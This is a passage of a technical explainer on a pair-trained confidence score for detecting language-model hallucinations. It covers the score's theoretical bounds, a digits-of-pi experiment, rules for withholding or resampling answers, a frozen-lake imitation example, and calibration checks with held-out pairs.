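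$$\mathbb{E}[p]^2 = \mathbb{E}[p\,I]^2 \le \mathbb{E}[p^2]\;\mathbb{E}[I^2] = \mathbb{E}[p^2]\;P(p > 0)$$

Dividing both sides by $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$ gives $P(p > 0) \ge C$, and so

$$P(p = 0) \le 1 - C$$

The probability is a share of the questions in the group, since for any particular digit of π, "That is 7" is either true or false. A $C$ of 0.1 guarantees that the source might give that reply to at least 10% of the questions that the model cannot tell apart from this one.

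Theorem 4.5 of Johnson and colleagues extends the limit to answers the model generates itself. The share of hallucinations among them is at most 1 minus their average $C$. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with an average $C$ of 0.97, we should expect at most 30 hallucinations.

The theorem holds only if the choice of answer, and of whether to answer at all, depends on the question solely through the model's own probabilities. Discarding answers with a low $C$ is allowed because $C$ comes from those probabilities, and the rules for withholding answers rely on this. Selecting answers with outside knowledge of the truth violates the condition. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with a $C$ of 0.9 each, and 100 of them are false. If somebody who knows the facts picks out those 100, the formula still gives a limit of 10% for that group, although every answer in it is false. A benchmark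 made up of questions that similar models got wrong could have much the same effect, so a poor result there would not show that the scores were miscalibrated on ordinary questions.

A statistical hallucination is an answer that the source never gives, so a mistake that the source makes once in a million answers does not count. This strictness matters little, because raising the zero probabilities to one in a million hardly changes the score and barely weakens the guarantee. Johnson and colleagues prove their theorem with Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall a given distance below its average. The guarantee therefore extends to answers that the source gives much more rarely than predicted. With a $C$ of 0.9, at most 10% of the questions in the group can have a true probability of zero, and at most about 12% can have one below a tenth of the prediction.

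### The interval around a predicted probability

$V$ is useful when the probability itself is of interest, as with a coin or a medical diagnosis. Theorem 4.2 gives an interval for the true probability. For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\left(\,|p - p_1| \ge \sqrt{V/\beta}\,\right) \le \beta$$

This is Chebyshev's inequality. $V$ is the average squared error in the group. If more than 5% of the questions had a squared error of at least $20V$, those questions alone would raise the average above $V$. So for at least 95% of the questions, the true probability lies within $\sqrt{20V}$, or about 4.5 times the typical error, of the prediction.

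Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance of heads for a group of coins, with a $V$ of 0.0005. Then at least 95% of the coins have a chance of heads within 10 percentage points of 50%. For the coins with a 90% or 10% chance of heads, $V$ was 0.16, and the formula gives plus or minus 179 points, which is useless because it includes every probability. The inequality has to hold for every distribution with the given variance, so the interval is often much wider than a particular distribution requires.

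The interval doesn't help much with the unknown digit either. "That is 7" has a predicted probability of 0.005 and a typical error of 0.015, so the 95% interval runs from zero to about 0.072, which includes both possible true values, 0 and 0.05.

For hallucinations, only errors in one direction matter, since the danger is that the true probability is lower than predicted. Cantelli's inequality gives a slightly better limit for this case. The true probability falls to or below

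$$p_1 - \sqrt{V\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} - 1\right)}$$

for at most a share $\beta$ of the questions. This limit is above zero exactly when $C$ is greater than $1 - \beta$, so the test for hallucinations and the one-sided interval are two forms of the same result. A $C$ above 0.95 means that, for at least 95% of the questions, the true probability is not only above zero but above a positive number that one can calculate. With a $C$ of 0.98, for example, that number is 38% of the predicted probability.

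### When the limit is far too high

$1 - C$ is exact only when the two sides of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in the proof are equal, which requires $p$ to have the same value wherever it is not zero. The digit example meets this condition because the source gives the reply with probability either 0 or 0.05. Johnson and colleagues point out that their π task comes close by design, since the wording of true replies follows the same probabilities for every digit.

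Ordinary questions are less tidy. Suppose that the model knows the digit is 7, but its questions come from two collections that it cannot tell apart. In one of them, the writers say "That is 7" with probability 0.01, and in the other they do so with probability 0.09. Both answers in a pair come from the same collection, so seeing the first one helps to predict the style of the second. The average of $p$ is 0.05 and the average of $p^2$ is 0.0041, so

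$$C = \frac{0.05^2}{0.0041} \approx 0.61$$

The limit on hallucinations is 39%, but no hallucination is possible because the source gives the reply in both collections. The score has detected a real gap in the model's knowledge, but the gap concerns style.

A better formula could not fix this, because the pairs lack the necessary information. Imagine another group in which the source never gives the reply to 39% of the questions and gives it with probability 0.082 to the other 61%. The averages of $p$ and $p^2$ are again 0.05 and 0.0041. A calibrated model therefore predicts the same $p_1$ and $p_2$ for both groups, although 39% of the replies would be hallucinations in this group and none would be in the first. Any limit that uses only these two numbers and is valid for both groups must be at least 39%.

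Ahdritz and colleagues showed that $k$ independent answers per question determine the averages of the first $k$ powers of $p$, so more answers would eventually help. A third answer would make almost no difference here, because the best limit from the first three averages is still 38.6%. Four answers would be enough to show that $p$ is never zero in the group with two styles. The first four averages determine the average of $(p - 0.01)^2 (p - 0.09)^2$, which is zero for this group, so $p$ must always be either 0.01 or 0.09.

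A low $C$ is therefore much weaker evidence than a high one. If the model is calibrated, a $C$ of 0.98 limits hallucinations to 2%, but the remaining uncertainty can be about fact or style. A $C$ of 0.3 may mean that the claim is probably false, or that the model can't predict how people would phrase it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the score would still be useful in such cases as a general measure of uncertainty, but would overestimate the chance of hallucination.

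### Why long answers get low scores

When an answer depends on several unknowns, their effects on the score multiply. Suppose that the probability of an answer is a product $ab$, where $a$ depends on one thing the model does not know and $b$ on another. If the two are independent within the group, the average of a product is the product of the averages, and

$$C = \frac{\mathbb{E}[ab]^2}{\mathbb{E}[a^2 b^2]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a]^2}{\mathbb{E}[a^2]} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[b]^2}{\mathbb{E}[b^2]}$$

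Each factor is the score that one unknown would produce by itself. The same holds for any number of independent unknowns.

This is appropriate for facts. If a short biography contains ten independent claims and each has a 90% chance of being true, the text gets a $C$ of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The limit on hallucinations is then 65%, which is the chance that at least one claim is false. Claims that depend on the same unknown need not each lower the score. "That is 7, an odd number, spelled with 5 letters" still gets a $C$ of 0.1 if the digit is unknown, since the second and third parts follow from the first.

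Style has the same effect on the score, even though it doesn't make the text less accurate. Suppose a model's predictions of the source's word choices are typically off by a tenth of the predicted probability, so that each choice contributes a factor of 0.99. If the errors are independent, 50 such choices reduce $C$ to 0.61, 200 reduce it to 0.13, and 500 reduce it to less than 0.01. An accurate essay could therefore score near zero, and the formula would give an upper bound of about 99% on its chance of being a hallucination, which is too loose to be useful.

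This problem differs from the effect of length on ordinary log-probabilities, where every token that is less than certain lowers the total. In $C$, a token does not lower the score if the model already gives it the same probability as the source would at that point, even if it is one of many possible words. A long answer keeps a high score if this is true of every token. That seems unlikely for most real writing, since authors differ in style and the model can rarely identify the author from the question.

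The logarithm of $C$ is a sum over tokens, so it shows which tokens lowered the score. Each token contributes its log-probability in the first copy minus its log-probability in the second. In the reply "That's spelled S E V E N" for an unknown digit, the letter S has a probability of 0.2 in the first copy, because only "six" and "seven" begin with S, and 1 in the second. The next letter, E, has a probability of 0.5 in the first copy and 1 in the second. The remaining letters are certain in both, so the score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The trained model's score for this reply was 0.094. Johnson and colleagues also found this pattern in their samples. Seeing the first copy usually raised the probability of the tokens that stated something about the digit and had little effect on the opening words. In a longer text, this breakdown could show whether a low score comes from a date or from the choice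 of adjectives. But someone would have to decide which tokens state facts, and the guarantee applies only to the score of the whole answer.

Length also magnifies calibration errors. If a model's log-probabilities for the second copy are too low by 0.01 per token, the total for a 100-token answer is too low by 1, and $C$ is 2.7 times too high. A score that should be 0.5 would be 1.36.

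## The digits-of-pi experiment

The limit on hallucinations holds only for a model that is calibrated on pairs, and training on text is not guaranteed to produce one. Johnson and colleagues checked this on an invented task about the digits of π. They wrote the source themselves as a short set of rules for generating replies, so they could determine, for any sentence and any digit, whether the source would ever give that reply.

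### A source that never errs

Each request names a position after the decimal point, as in "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The source replies with one of eight openings, such as "That's" or "Sure, it is", followed by a statement that names the digit, calls it odd or even, spells out its name, or counts the letters in its name. The digit can be named with a word or a numeral, with or without "the number" in front. This makes 56 true replies for each digit, plus the noncommittal "Reply hazy, try again". Across all ten digits, the source uses only 441 different sentences. It never gives a false reply, so the model is trained without any examples of errors.

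Some digits come up much more often than others. For each request, the researchers drew a success rate between 0.001 and 0.1, then asked for the digit whose position equalled the number of attempts until the first success. About 91% of the requests therefore concern the first 100 digits. The model was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 19 million parameters. The researchers trained it from scratch for 50,000 steps, with 1,024 requests per step and two replies to each, which makes 51.2 million pairs. From these settings one can calculate how often each digit should have come up:

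| Position of the digit | Share of requests | Expected number of pairs in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 2.6 million |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 51,000 |
| 236 | 1 in 5,700 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 135,000 | 380 |
| 2,506 | 1 in 2.2 million | 24 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 4.5 million | 11 |

The model learned digit 236 but not digit 2506. A person taking notes could easily have worked out digit 2506 from 24 pairs of true replies, so the information was in the data and the model failed to retain it. The score should therefore detect a gap in what the model learned, whether or not the training data had the same gap.

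The two replies in each pair have to be sampled separately. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025), which extends pair training to numerical predictions, proves that a model trained on pairs containing the same answer twice can estimate only its total uncertainty. In the π task, such a model would learn that the second reply always copies the first. It would give the copy a probability of 1, and $C$ would equal the plain probability of the reply. The true reply "That is 8" about digit 236 would then score 0.02 instead of 0.99.

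After training, Johnson and colleagues sampled 120 first answers for each of the first 3,000 digits, or 360,000 in all. During sampling, they blocked every token with a predicted probability below 0.5%, which prevented some of the more outlandish errors. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the rules could not have produced it for that digit.

### Fabrications that agree with each other

The score does not require sampling second answers, but the researchers sampled some to see what the model had learned. For digit 2506, the first answers were often plausible fabrications, and the second answer almost always agreed with the first. For example, after a first answer of "seven", a consistent second answer might say that the digit is odd or that its name has five letters.

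Training on pairs encourages a model that has not learned a digit to take it from the first answer, because both answers in a training pair are true of the same digit.

The agreement between the two answers is no evidence that either is true, because the second answer would have been just as likely to agree with a different fabrication. In a few cases the two answers conflicted or made no sense together, and then the second tended to be more accurate.

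Digit 236 is an eight, and here the two answers usually agree because both are true. They differ when the first answer is wrong. For example, one sampled first answer was "Sure, that is spelled with 8 letters", and the second answer contradicted it because the model had learned that the digit's name has five letters.

This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because no digit has a name with eight letters and so the model had never seen the sentence in any context. It had often seen "That's seven", which is also false for digit 236, and might have accepted that. The training loss does not directly constrain what the model predicts after "That's seven" for digit 236, because the source never produces that statement for that digit and so no training pair for it begins that way.

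### Reading the scores

Scoring the same text twice puts a number on this dependence. These are some of the replies sampled for digit 2506. The last column is the score that a calibrated model would give if it considered all ten digits equally likely:

| Reply about digit 2506 | Log-probability as first answer | Log-probability after a copy of itself | $C$ | $C$ with no information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
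| "That's an even number" | −3.671 | −3.042 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| "That is spelled with 5 letters" | −5.281 | −4.020 | 0.28 | 0.3 |
| "That's the number six" | −4.649 | −3.403 | 0.29 | 0.1 |
| "Sure, that's six" | −4.798 | −3.429 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| "That's spelled S E V E N" | −6.109 | −3.747 | 0.094 | 0.1 |
| "It is spelled T H R E E" | −6.976 | −4.354 | 0.073 | 0.1 |

The probability of "That's spelled S E V E N" rises from 0.22% to 2.4%, so the model should be about 9% confident that the digit is seven.

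The scores fit together fairly well as probabilities of the claims. Three, seven and eight are the digits whose names have five letters. The scores for three and seven add up to 0.17, and the score for "5 letters" is 0.28, which leaves about 0.11 for eight. Both replies about six score well above 0.1, so the model leaned towards six but was far from sure of it. These two replies make the same claim, so a perfectly calibrated model would have given them the same score. The difference between their scores, 0.25 and 0.29, gives some idea of the noise in the scores.

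For digit 236, a copy of the reply changes very little:

| Reply about digit 236 | Log-probability as first answer | Log-probability after a copy of itself | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That is 8" | −3.954 | −3.940 | 0.99 |
| "Sure, it's spelled with 5 letters" | −4.783 | −4.739 | 0.96 |
| "Sure, that is spelled with 5 letters" | −4.846 | −4.776 | 0.93 |
| "That's eight" | −2.858 | −2.905 | 1.05 |
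| "Sure, that's spelled E I G H T" | −3.811 | −3.957 | 1.16 |

The gains for digit 2506 come mostly from the tokens that state the fact. In "That's an even number", only "even" depends on the digit. A model with no information should give it half the available probability the first time and all of it the second, a gain of 0.69 in log-probability. The whole reply gained 0.63. In "That is spelled with 5 letters", only "5" depends on the digit. Its expected gain is 1.20, and the whole reply gained 1.26. The opening words usually gained little, because the source generates them independently for each reply.

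### How often the low scores were right

To test the limit on hallucinations, Johnson and colleagues sorted the sampled replies into bins by $C$ and counted the false ones in each bin. Where $C$ was below 1, the share of false replies was generally slightly lower than $1 - C$, as the theorem requires.

If the model were perfectly calibrated, its hallucination rate on this source would be exactly $1 - C$, so the small gap probably arises because the model is underconfident. The mix of questions could also contribute, because the theorem averages over requests as they occur in training, whereas the test weighted every position equally. Two thirds of the tested digits lie beyond position 1,000, compared with only 0.4% of the digits requested in training. But the digits of π follow no obvious pattern, so the difference in weighting should matter little among digits the model cannot tell apart.

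The researchers also compared confidence with accuracy along the sequence. For each digit, they calculated the average $C$ of its 120 replies and the share that were correct. They then averaged both over blocks of 40 neighbouring digits, which are about equally hard because they come up about equally often. The two curves stayed close together after the researchers removed extreme scores.

A confidence score can also be used to rank replies, so that one can keep the best and drop the rest. Johnson and colleagues ranked the same replies in five ways and tracked the hallucination rate, the share of kept replies that were false, as they kept more replies. Four of the rankings used total log-probability, average log-probability per token, and two versions of semantic clustering, which scores a reply by how many other samples have the same meaning. The fifth used $C$, with a correction for scores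 above 1, and its hallucination rate was similar to or lower than the others.

The sampled replies show why the two log-probability rankings work poorly. Ranking by total log-probability puts "That's an even number", a guess about digit 2506 (−3.671), above "That is 8", a fact about digit 236 (−3.954). Averaging over tokens can make the ranking worse. If each word and each spelled-out letter counts as one token, "That is 8" averages −1.32 per token, while the fabricated "That's spelled S E V E N" averages −0.87. The fabrication ranks higher because its last three letters follow automatically from the first two, which raises the average.

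Clustering could use a lookup table of equivalent replies here, an advantage it lacks in ordinary use. The table was also a handicap, though, because it treated "Sure, it's the number 3" and "That is three" as equivalent, but not "It's the number three" and "It's spelled T H R E E". Even if the model has learned a digit perfectly, its true replies therefore fall into several clusters, with the less common kinds of statement in small ones. A method that checked whether two replies could both be true, rather than whether they mean the same thing, might have done better.

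The researchers tried clustering with groups of 10 samples and with all 120. Scoring by $C$ needs no extra samples but requires a model trained on pairs, whereas clustering works with an ordinary model. The comparison covers one small model on a task whose replies vary in content by design. It is good evidence that $C$ can be used to distinguish variety from ignorance when the two are mixed, but much weaker evidence about how the methods would rank on other models and tasks.

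### Scores of 10,000

A calibrated model's $C$ cannot exceed 1, but some of the measured scores did. Most of those slightly above 1 belonged to correct replies, such as the spelling of "eight", which scored 1.16. A few scores were far higher. The log-probability of "Sure, that is spelled with 8 letters" fell from −8.958 to −18.563, which gives a $C$ of about 15,000. For digit 2506, the log-probability of the garbled "That's spelled E two" fell from −11.261 to −19.752, which gives about 4,900. Ranked by $C$ alone, these replies would be the most trustworthy.

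A score above 1 means that a reply became less probable after the model saw it. Like the negative variances of the image models, this cannot be right for two independent draws from the same source. A calibrated model would also have given both of these sentences a probability of zero from the start, because the source never uses them, and $C$ would then be zero by definition.

The trained model was close to this ideal in the second position but not in the first. "Sure, that is spelled with 5 letters" differs from the mistaken reply only in the number, so comparing the two isolates that token. In the first position, the model gave "8" about 1.6% as much probability as "5". After a copy of the reply, the ratio was about one in a million. Sampling happened to pick the unlikely "8", and dividing its small probability in the first position by its far smaller probability in the second gave an enormous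 score.

If the model had repeated the incorrect "8 letters" as readily as it repeated "5 letters", $C$ would have been about 0.015, and any sensible threshold would have removed the reply. The score failed because the model's second prediction was better than its first. Johnson and colleagues found that most of the outliers arose this way, from a wrong first answer that the second pass corrected. They attribute the problem to the difficulty of making calibrated predictions over all possible pairs of sequences.

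One such outlier also distorts an average. If one of a digit's 120 replies scores 15,000 and the others score about 1, the average is about 126, and the limit on hallucinations becomes negative. The researchers therefore had to remove extreme scores before comparing average confidence with accuracy.

For ranking, they recommend $|1 - C|$ in place of $1 - C$. The two are equal for a calibrated model, and the first also marks down scores far above 1. They tried two other repairs as well, one that caps $C$ at 1 and one that replaces any $C$ above 1 by $1/C$. The table shows what each rule does with four of the replies, where a lower number means a better rank:

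| Reply | $C$ | $1 - C$ | $\lvert 1 - C \rvert$ | Capped at 1 | With $1/C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That is 8" (true) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "Sure, that's spelled E I G H T" (true) | 1.16 | −0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.14 |
| "That's spelled S E V E N" (a guess) | 0.094 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "Sure, that is spelled with 8 letters" (false) | 15,000 | −15,000 | 15,000 | 0 | 0.9999 |

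Plain $1 - C$ ranks the absurd, false reply first. In the experiment, this rule led to high hallucination rates at strict thresholds because only outliers remained. With the cap, the false reply ties with the true spelling of "eight". Only the other two rules rank the false reply last.

The theory does not cover scores above 1, so the choice among these rules depends on what works in practice. The data roughly support $|1 - C|$. Replies with a score between 1 and 2 were usually correct, accuracy fell quickly above 2, and most replies with extremely high scores were wrong. The rule is too harsh on part of the range between 1 and 2, because it ranks a reply that scores 1.9 the same as one that scores 0.1. Foglia and colleagues make a similar choice with numerical predictions. Their measure of ignorance is a covariance that would equal a variance in a calibrated model, but a trained model can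 produce negative values, so they use its absolute value. Both methods treat an impossible value as a warning sign, but its size no longer has the meaning that the theorems give it.

### From digits to ordinary questions

The experiment shows that a language model can learn this kind of cheating from pairs alone, without truth labels or examples of falsehoods, and that the resulting score can closely track the real error rate. A synthetic task was the right choice because, with ordinary text, nobody has a list of everything the source might say, so statistical hallucinations can't be counted exactly.

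The task also lacks most of what makes ordinary questions difficult. Each reply is only a few words long and depends on a single unknown, the digit, so the experiment largely avoids the loose limits caused by differences in style and the low scores caused by many independent unknowns. Every tested position had probably also appeared in training, if only about eleven times, with a new pair of replies each time. A company that pays experts to answer questions twice will have only a tiny fraction of 51 million pairs, and its users will ask questions that appear in none of them. The π model was also trained on pairs from the start, so the experiment did not test the fine-tuning that Johnson and colleagues suggest for large models.

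Calibration is the hardest part to extrapolate to large models. The source has only 441 sentences, yet after 51 million pairs the model still gave some probability to sentences outside that set, and a few of these received scores in the thousands. Ordinary English allows vastly more sentences, but large models rarely write anything as garbled as "That's spelled E two", so such outliers may be less common with them. Encouragingly, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2026) reports that base models, which are pretrained but not tuned further, are remarkably well calibrated about the meanings of their answers when measured by sampling. However, $C$ requires more than that, because it compares the probabilities of exact texts and depends on how the model's prediction changes after a first answer, a situation that ordinary pretraining does not teach with independent pairs.

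## Using the score to withhold or choose an answer

A program can use the score to decide which of a model's answers to show. The operator picks a tolerance β, the largest acceptable share of hallucinations among the answers shown, and the program accepts an answer only if $1 - C$ is below β. Johnson and colleagues propose three ways to do this:

- Filtering: the model generates one answer, and the program stays silent if $1 - C$ exceeds β.
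- Resampling: the model keeps generating answers until one passes.
- Search: the program returns the most probable of all the answers that pass, and abstains if none does.

### The three rules on one question

Suppose there are 100 questions about digits of π that a calibrated model can't tell apart. The digit is 8 in 90 of them and 3 in the other ten. The source names the digit half of the time, calls it even or odd a quarter of the time, and counts the letters in its name 24% of the time. The remaining 1% of its replies are "Reply hazy, try again". The model's scores are then the same for all 100 questions:

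| Reply | Questions for which it is valid | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That is 8" | 90 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| "That is 3" | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "It is even" | 90 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| "It is odd" | 10 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| "It is spelled with 5 letters" | 100 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1 |
| "Reply hazy, try again" | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

With a β of 0.05, only the last two replies pass. Filtering leaves the user without an answer 75% of the time. Resampling takes four attempts on average and returns "5 letters" 96% of the time and the hazy reply the other 4%. Search always returns "5 letters". The rules all avoid hallucinations here, but they never name the digit.

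With a β of 0.2, only "That is 3" and "It is odd" fail. Search now returns "That is 8", which is false for ten of the 100 questions. Filtering gives an answer 92.5% of the time, and 7.3% of those answers are false. Resampling always answers and has the same error rate as filtering. These rates are well below the tolerance because the answers that pass have a $1 - C$ of 0.1 or less.

Resampling never stops if no possible answer passes, so in practice it needs a limit on the number of attempts. A program can't score every possible sentence, so search over text has to be approximate. The program can draw many samples and return the most probable one that passes, which may miss a better answer but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

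Resampling and search depend more on calibration than filtering does. If the scores are right, resampling is harmless, because repeating a false answer does not make it more acceptable. But a trained model's scores contain errors. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question, and one sample in 1,000 passes only because its score is wrong. Filtering would let a false answer through once in 1,000 attempts, while resampling until an answer passes would give the user a false answer every time. Testing $|1 - C|$ instead of $1 - C$ blocks scores in the thousands, like those in the π experiment, but not scores that are wrongly near 1.

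### What the guarantee covers

If the model is calibrated on pairs and β is 0.05, at most 5% of the answers the program gives should be statistical hallucinations, on average over questions. The limit does not apply to any single question. In the example, "That is 8" has the same score for all 100 questions, including the ten for which it is certainly false.

Withholding an answer does not count as a success in this rate, which is an advantage over some other guarantees. Conformal factuality methods, for example, use a set of checked responses to choose a threshold, then delete doubtful claims so that a promised share of responses contains no unsupported claim. A response with every claim deleted meets this standard automatically. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports two cases in which only 78% and 72% of the non-empty answers were fully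 supported, although the rate over all responses was higher. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) proposes measuring factuality only on non-empty outputs, and also measuring the share of outputs that are non-empty. Johnson and colleagues' guarantee already applies only to answers given, but a program that answers one question in a thousand can satisfy it, so an operator would still need to know how many questions the program answers.

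The theorem's condition applies here too. The model's own pair predictions must be the only information about the question used to decide whether to answer and which answer to give. A rule based only on these predictions treats all 100 questions in the example alike, so the questions it answers still contain nine eights for each three. The common ways of sampling text satisfy the condition, including those that make the output less random or exclude improbable tokens, and so does a fixed preference for short answers.

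The condition is easy to break by accident. A company might send every question to an older model first and pass on only those the older model can't answer. If the older model recognises 81 of the 90 eights and none of the threes, the new model receives nine eights and ten threes. Its predictions have not changed, so "That is 8" still has a $C$ of 0.9 and still passes with a β of 0.2. But the reply is now false for ten of the 19 questions. Users would have a similar effect if they looked up easy facts themselves and asked the model only about the rest.

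Even information contained in the question can cause this if the model's predictions don't reflect it. If all 90 eights came before position 2,000 and all ten threes after it, and the operator restricted the service to the later positions, every "That is 8" would be false. Selection with outside knowledge can also lower the error rate, as when a fact-checker deletes false answers, although this violates the condition too.

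### The pull towards vague answers

A strict tolerance should favour noncommittal replies. This is an inference from the definition of $C$, not a result of the π experiment. "Reply hazy, try again" has a $C$ of 1 however little a calibrated model knows about the digit. If the model has no idea which of the ten digits is right and β is 0.05, no other reply passes. Resampling would then always end with the hazy reply, and would take 100 attempts on average because the source gives that reply only once in 100 replies.

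For an unknown digit this is a good outcome, since the reply amounts to a refusal. It is a worse outcome when the model has partly learned the digit. In the example above, most users would probably rather have "That is 8", with a 90% chance of being true, than learn for certain that the digit's name has five letters. When the model has fully learned a digit, resampling does not favor hazy replies, because every true reply has a $C$ of 1 and the source's usual mix is reproduced. Search limits the effect further, since it picks the most probable answer that passes. Choosing the answer with the highest $C$ would be a mistake, because the hazy reply would then beat a specific answer with a $C$ of 0.99.

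Evasive replies score well only if the source uses them about equally often for all the questions that the model can't tell apart. Suppose that half of these questions are hard, and that experts reply "I'm not sure" to 20% of the hard ones and to none of the others. Seeing that reply then reveals that the question is hard, so the reply's $C$ is only 0.5. If the experts always know the answer, they never give this reply, so a calibrated model gives it a probability of zero and a $C$ of zero. Admitting ignorance would then meet the definition of a statistical hallucination. A model trained on such experts can abstain only by staying silent or by using a message that the operator has written for the purpose.

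One remedy for vagueness is to prefer the most specific answer that passes. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) applies this idea to long texts. Its system splits a response into single claims and asks the model how confident it is in each. For every claim below the threshold, the model writes less and less specific versions. The system keeps the most specific version that passes, drops the claim if none does, and has the model put the text back together. For example, Google's Bard chatbot wrongly stated in 2023 that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, a claim that would have been true without "very first".

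Across five language models and two sets of factual writing tasks, making doubtful claims more general gave a better trade-off between errors and information kept than deleting them, by up to 36% on the researchers' summary measure. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) also rewrites uncertain claims in more general terms, and reports that accuracy rises as specificity falls. Goren and colleagues mainly used the confidence that the model stated in words, so their results do not show how well the approach would work with $C$. The two could in principle be combined, because a ranking of answers by specificity that ignores the question would satisfy the condition behind the guarantee.

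### Crossing a frozen lake

The same rules can apply to actions. Developers of robots and self-driving cars often train a system to imitate an expert who has information that the system will lack, and *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) is one of several recent studies of when this works. Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, illustrate the danger with a frozen lake that has a patch of weak ice. The expert knows where the patch is and walks straight across the safe part. The learner can't see the patch, so it should walk round the lake, but the expert never shows it how to act without knowing where the ice is weak. In their experiment, the imitator always crossed the lake and earned an average reward of −26.6, whereas going round would have earned 4.

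An imitator can also become convinced that its dangerous choice is safe. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a self-delusion and explain it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so in records of the expert, the opened box always contains the prize. A model trained on these records, but not told where the prize is, picks each box half of the time. Once it has picked, it treats its own guess as evidence of what an expert knew and predicts a prize with certainty, when the correct probability is 50%. Ortega's group show that the model should instead treat its own actions as interventions, which give no evidence about the hidden facts that guided the expert. This requires knowing which facts influenced the expert's choices.

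Pair training turns this faulty inference into a warning. Two experts who both know where the prize is will open the same box, so a pair-trained model gives box 1 a probability of 0.5 as the first expert's choice and 1 as the second expert's choice after the first has opened it. $C$ is then 0.5, and $1 - C$ is exactly the chance of finding the frog.

Johnson and colleagues tested this on their own version of the frozen lake, which has nine squares, one of them unsafe, and a path around the edge. The simulated experts always see the unsafe square and never step on it. The researchers trained an 85-million-parameter transformer for 50,000 steps, with 512 pairs of expert routes per step, or 25.6 million pairs in total. Both routes in a pair had the same unsafe square. The model's map showed that square half of the time and otherwise marked every lake square with a question mark.

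The researchers then accepted a route only if $|1 - C|$ was at most 0.05. When the map showed the unsafe square, resampling produced a variety of routes like the experts', and search, which was approximate and chose among 6,400 sampled routes, returned one across the lake. When the map hid the square, both rules kept only routes around the lake.

A calibrated model would do this, assuming that each of the nine lake squares is equally likely to be the unsafe one. The straight route crosses three of them, and experts take it only if the unsafe square is one of the other six, so they take it in at most two thirds of cases. $C$ can't exceed that share, so $1 - C$ is at least 0.33, which is also the chance that an imitator on that route would step on the unsafe square. Even a route that touches one lake square has a $1 - C$ of at least 1/9, or 0.11, so a tolerance of 0.05 excludes every route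 over the ice.

The strict threshold also rejected some safe routes, even when the map showed the unsafe square. A route passes only if the two probabilities of the entire route agree to within about 5%, so small errors in the model's predictions can cause a rejection. The π model would have had the same problem, since two of the five true replies about digit 236 scored above would fail this test, with scores of 0.93 and 1.16. When the unsafe square is hidden, a route that is safe wherever that square is could also fail, because experts choose it more often when the ice blocks their shortcut, and its probability would then vary with the hidden position.

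Johnson and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and its design made a safe choice available. Crossing the middle of the lake earned 20 and going around it earned 19, and the experts chose partly at random, so many of the demonstrations went around. An expert who can see the ice has good reason to cross when the detour is long. If the experts had always crossed, a calibrated model would have given the safe route a probability of zero. The rules could still have rejected the dangerous routes, but there would have been no safe route to choose instead.

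Other remedies need more control over the expert. Warrington and colleagues repeatedly adjust a simulated expert until its behaviour is safe for the learner to imitate, so the learner can find a safe route that the original expert never took. Another approach is to let the learner act and ask the expert at each step what it would have done. This prevents the learner from mistaking its own actions for the expert's, but it does not reveal the detour if the expert would always cross. Pair training can work from recordings alone if they include two independent demonstrations of each situation with the same hidden facts.

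## Checking and correcting the estimates with held-out pairs

The guarantees for $C$ and $V$ assume a model calibrated on pairs, but trained models are only approximately calibrated. The π model gave a few replies scores in the thousands, and the image models sometimes predicted negative variances. Pairs held out of training can be used to measure and correct the errors in a model's estimates. So far, the methods with the strongest guarantees are for yes-or-no questions.

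### Measuring an error that nobody can observe

Let $y$ be 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and let $\hat p$ and $p$ be the predicted and true probabilities of a yes. With one answer per question, the obvious measure of error, $(y - \hat p)^2$, has an average of $(p - \hat p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which mixes the model's error with the randomness of the answer. If the model predicts 50% for heads on a coin flip, this measure is always 0.25, whether or not the coin is fair.

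With two independent answers, one can multiply the two differences instead of squaring one of them:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_1 - \hat p)(y_2 - \hat p) \;\big|\; x\big] = (p - \hat p)^2$$

For a fixed question, the two answers are independent, so the average of the product of the two differences is the product of their averages. Each difference averages $p - \hat p$, so the product averages $(p - \hat p)^2$, and the randomness in the individual answers does not affect this average.

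Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the model predicts 70%:

| Two flips | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 0.81 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| One of each | 0.18 | 0.3 × (−0.7) = −0.21 |
| Two tails | 0.01 | (−0.7) × (−0.7) = 0.49 |

The average is 0.0729 − 0.0378 + 0.0049 = 0.04, which is the square of the 20-point error. No single product is 0.04, and one is negative, so a single pair gives almost no information about its own question. But the average of the products over many questions is an unbiased estimate of the model's mean squared error, without anyone observing $p$. The identity holds for any prediction, including one from an ordinary model that wasn't trained on pairs. Like the training, it requires the two answers to be independent.

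### A correction factor for the variance

Johnson and colleagues use this identity to build intervals that remain valid for a badly calibrated model. Their Algorithm 1 takes a set of $N$ held-out questions with two answers each, the model's predictions $\hat p$ and variance estimates $\hat V$, a small number $\varepsilon$ and a tolerance $\alpha$. It has three steps:

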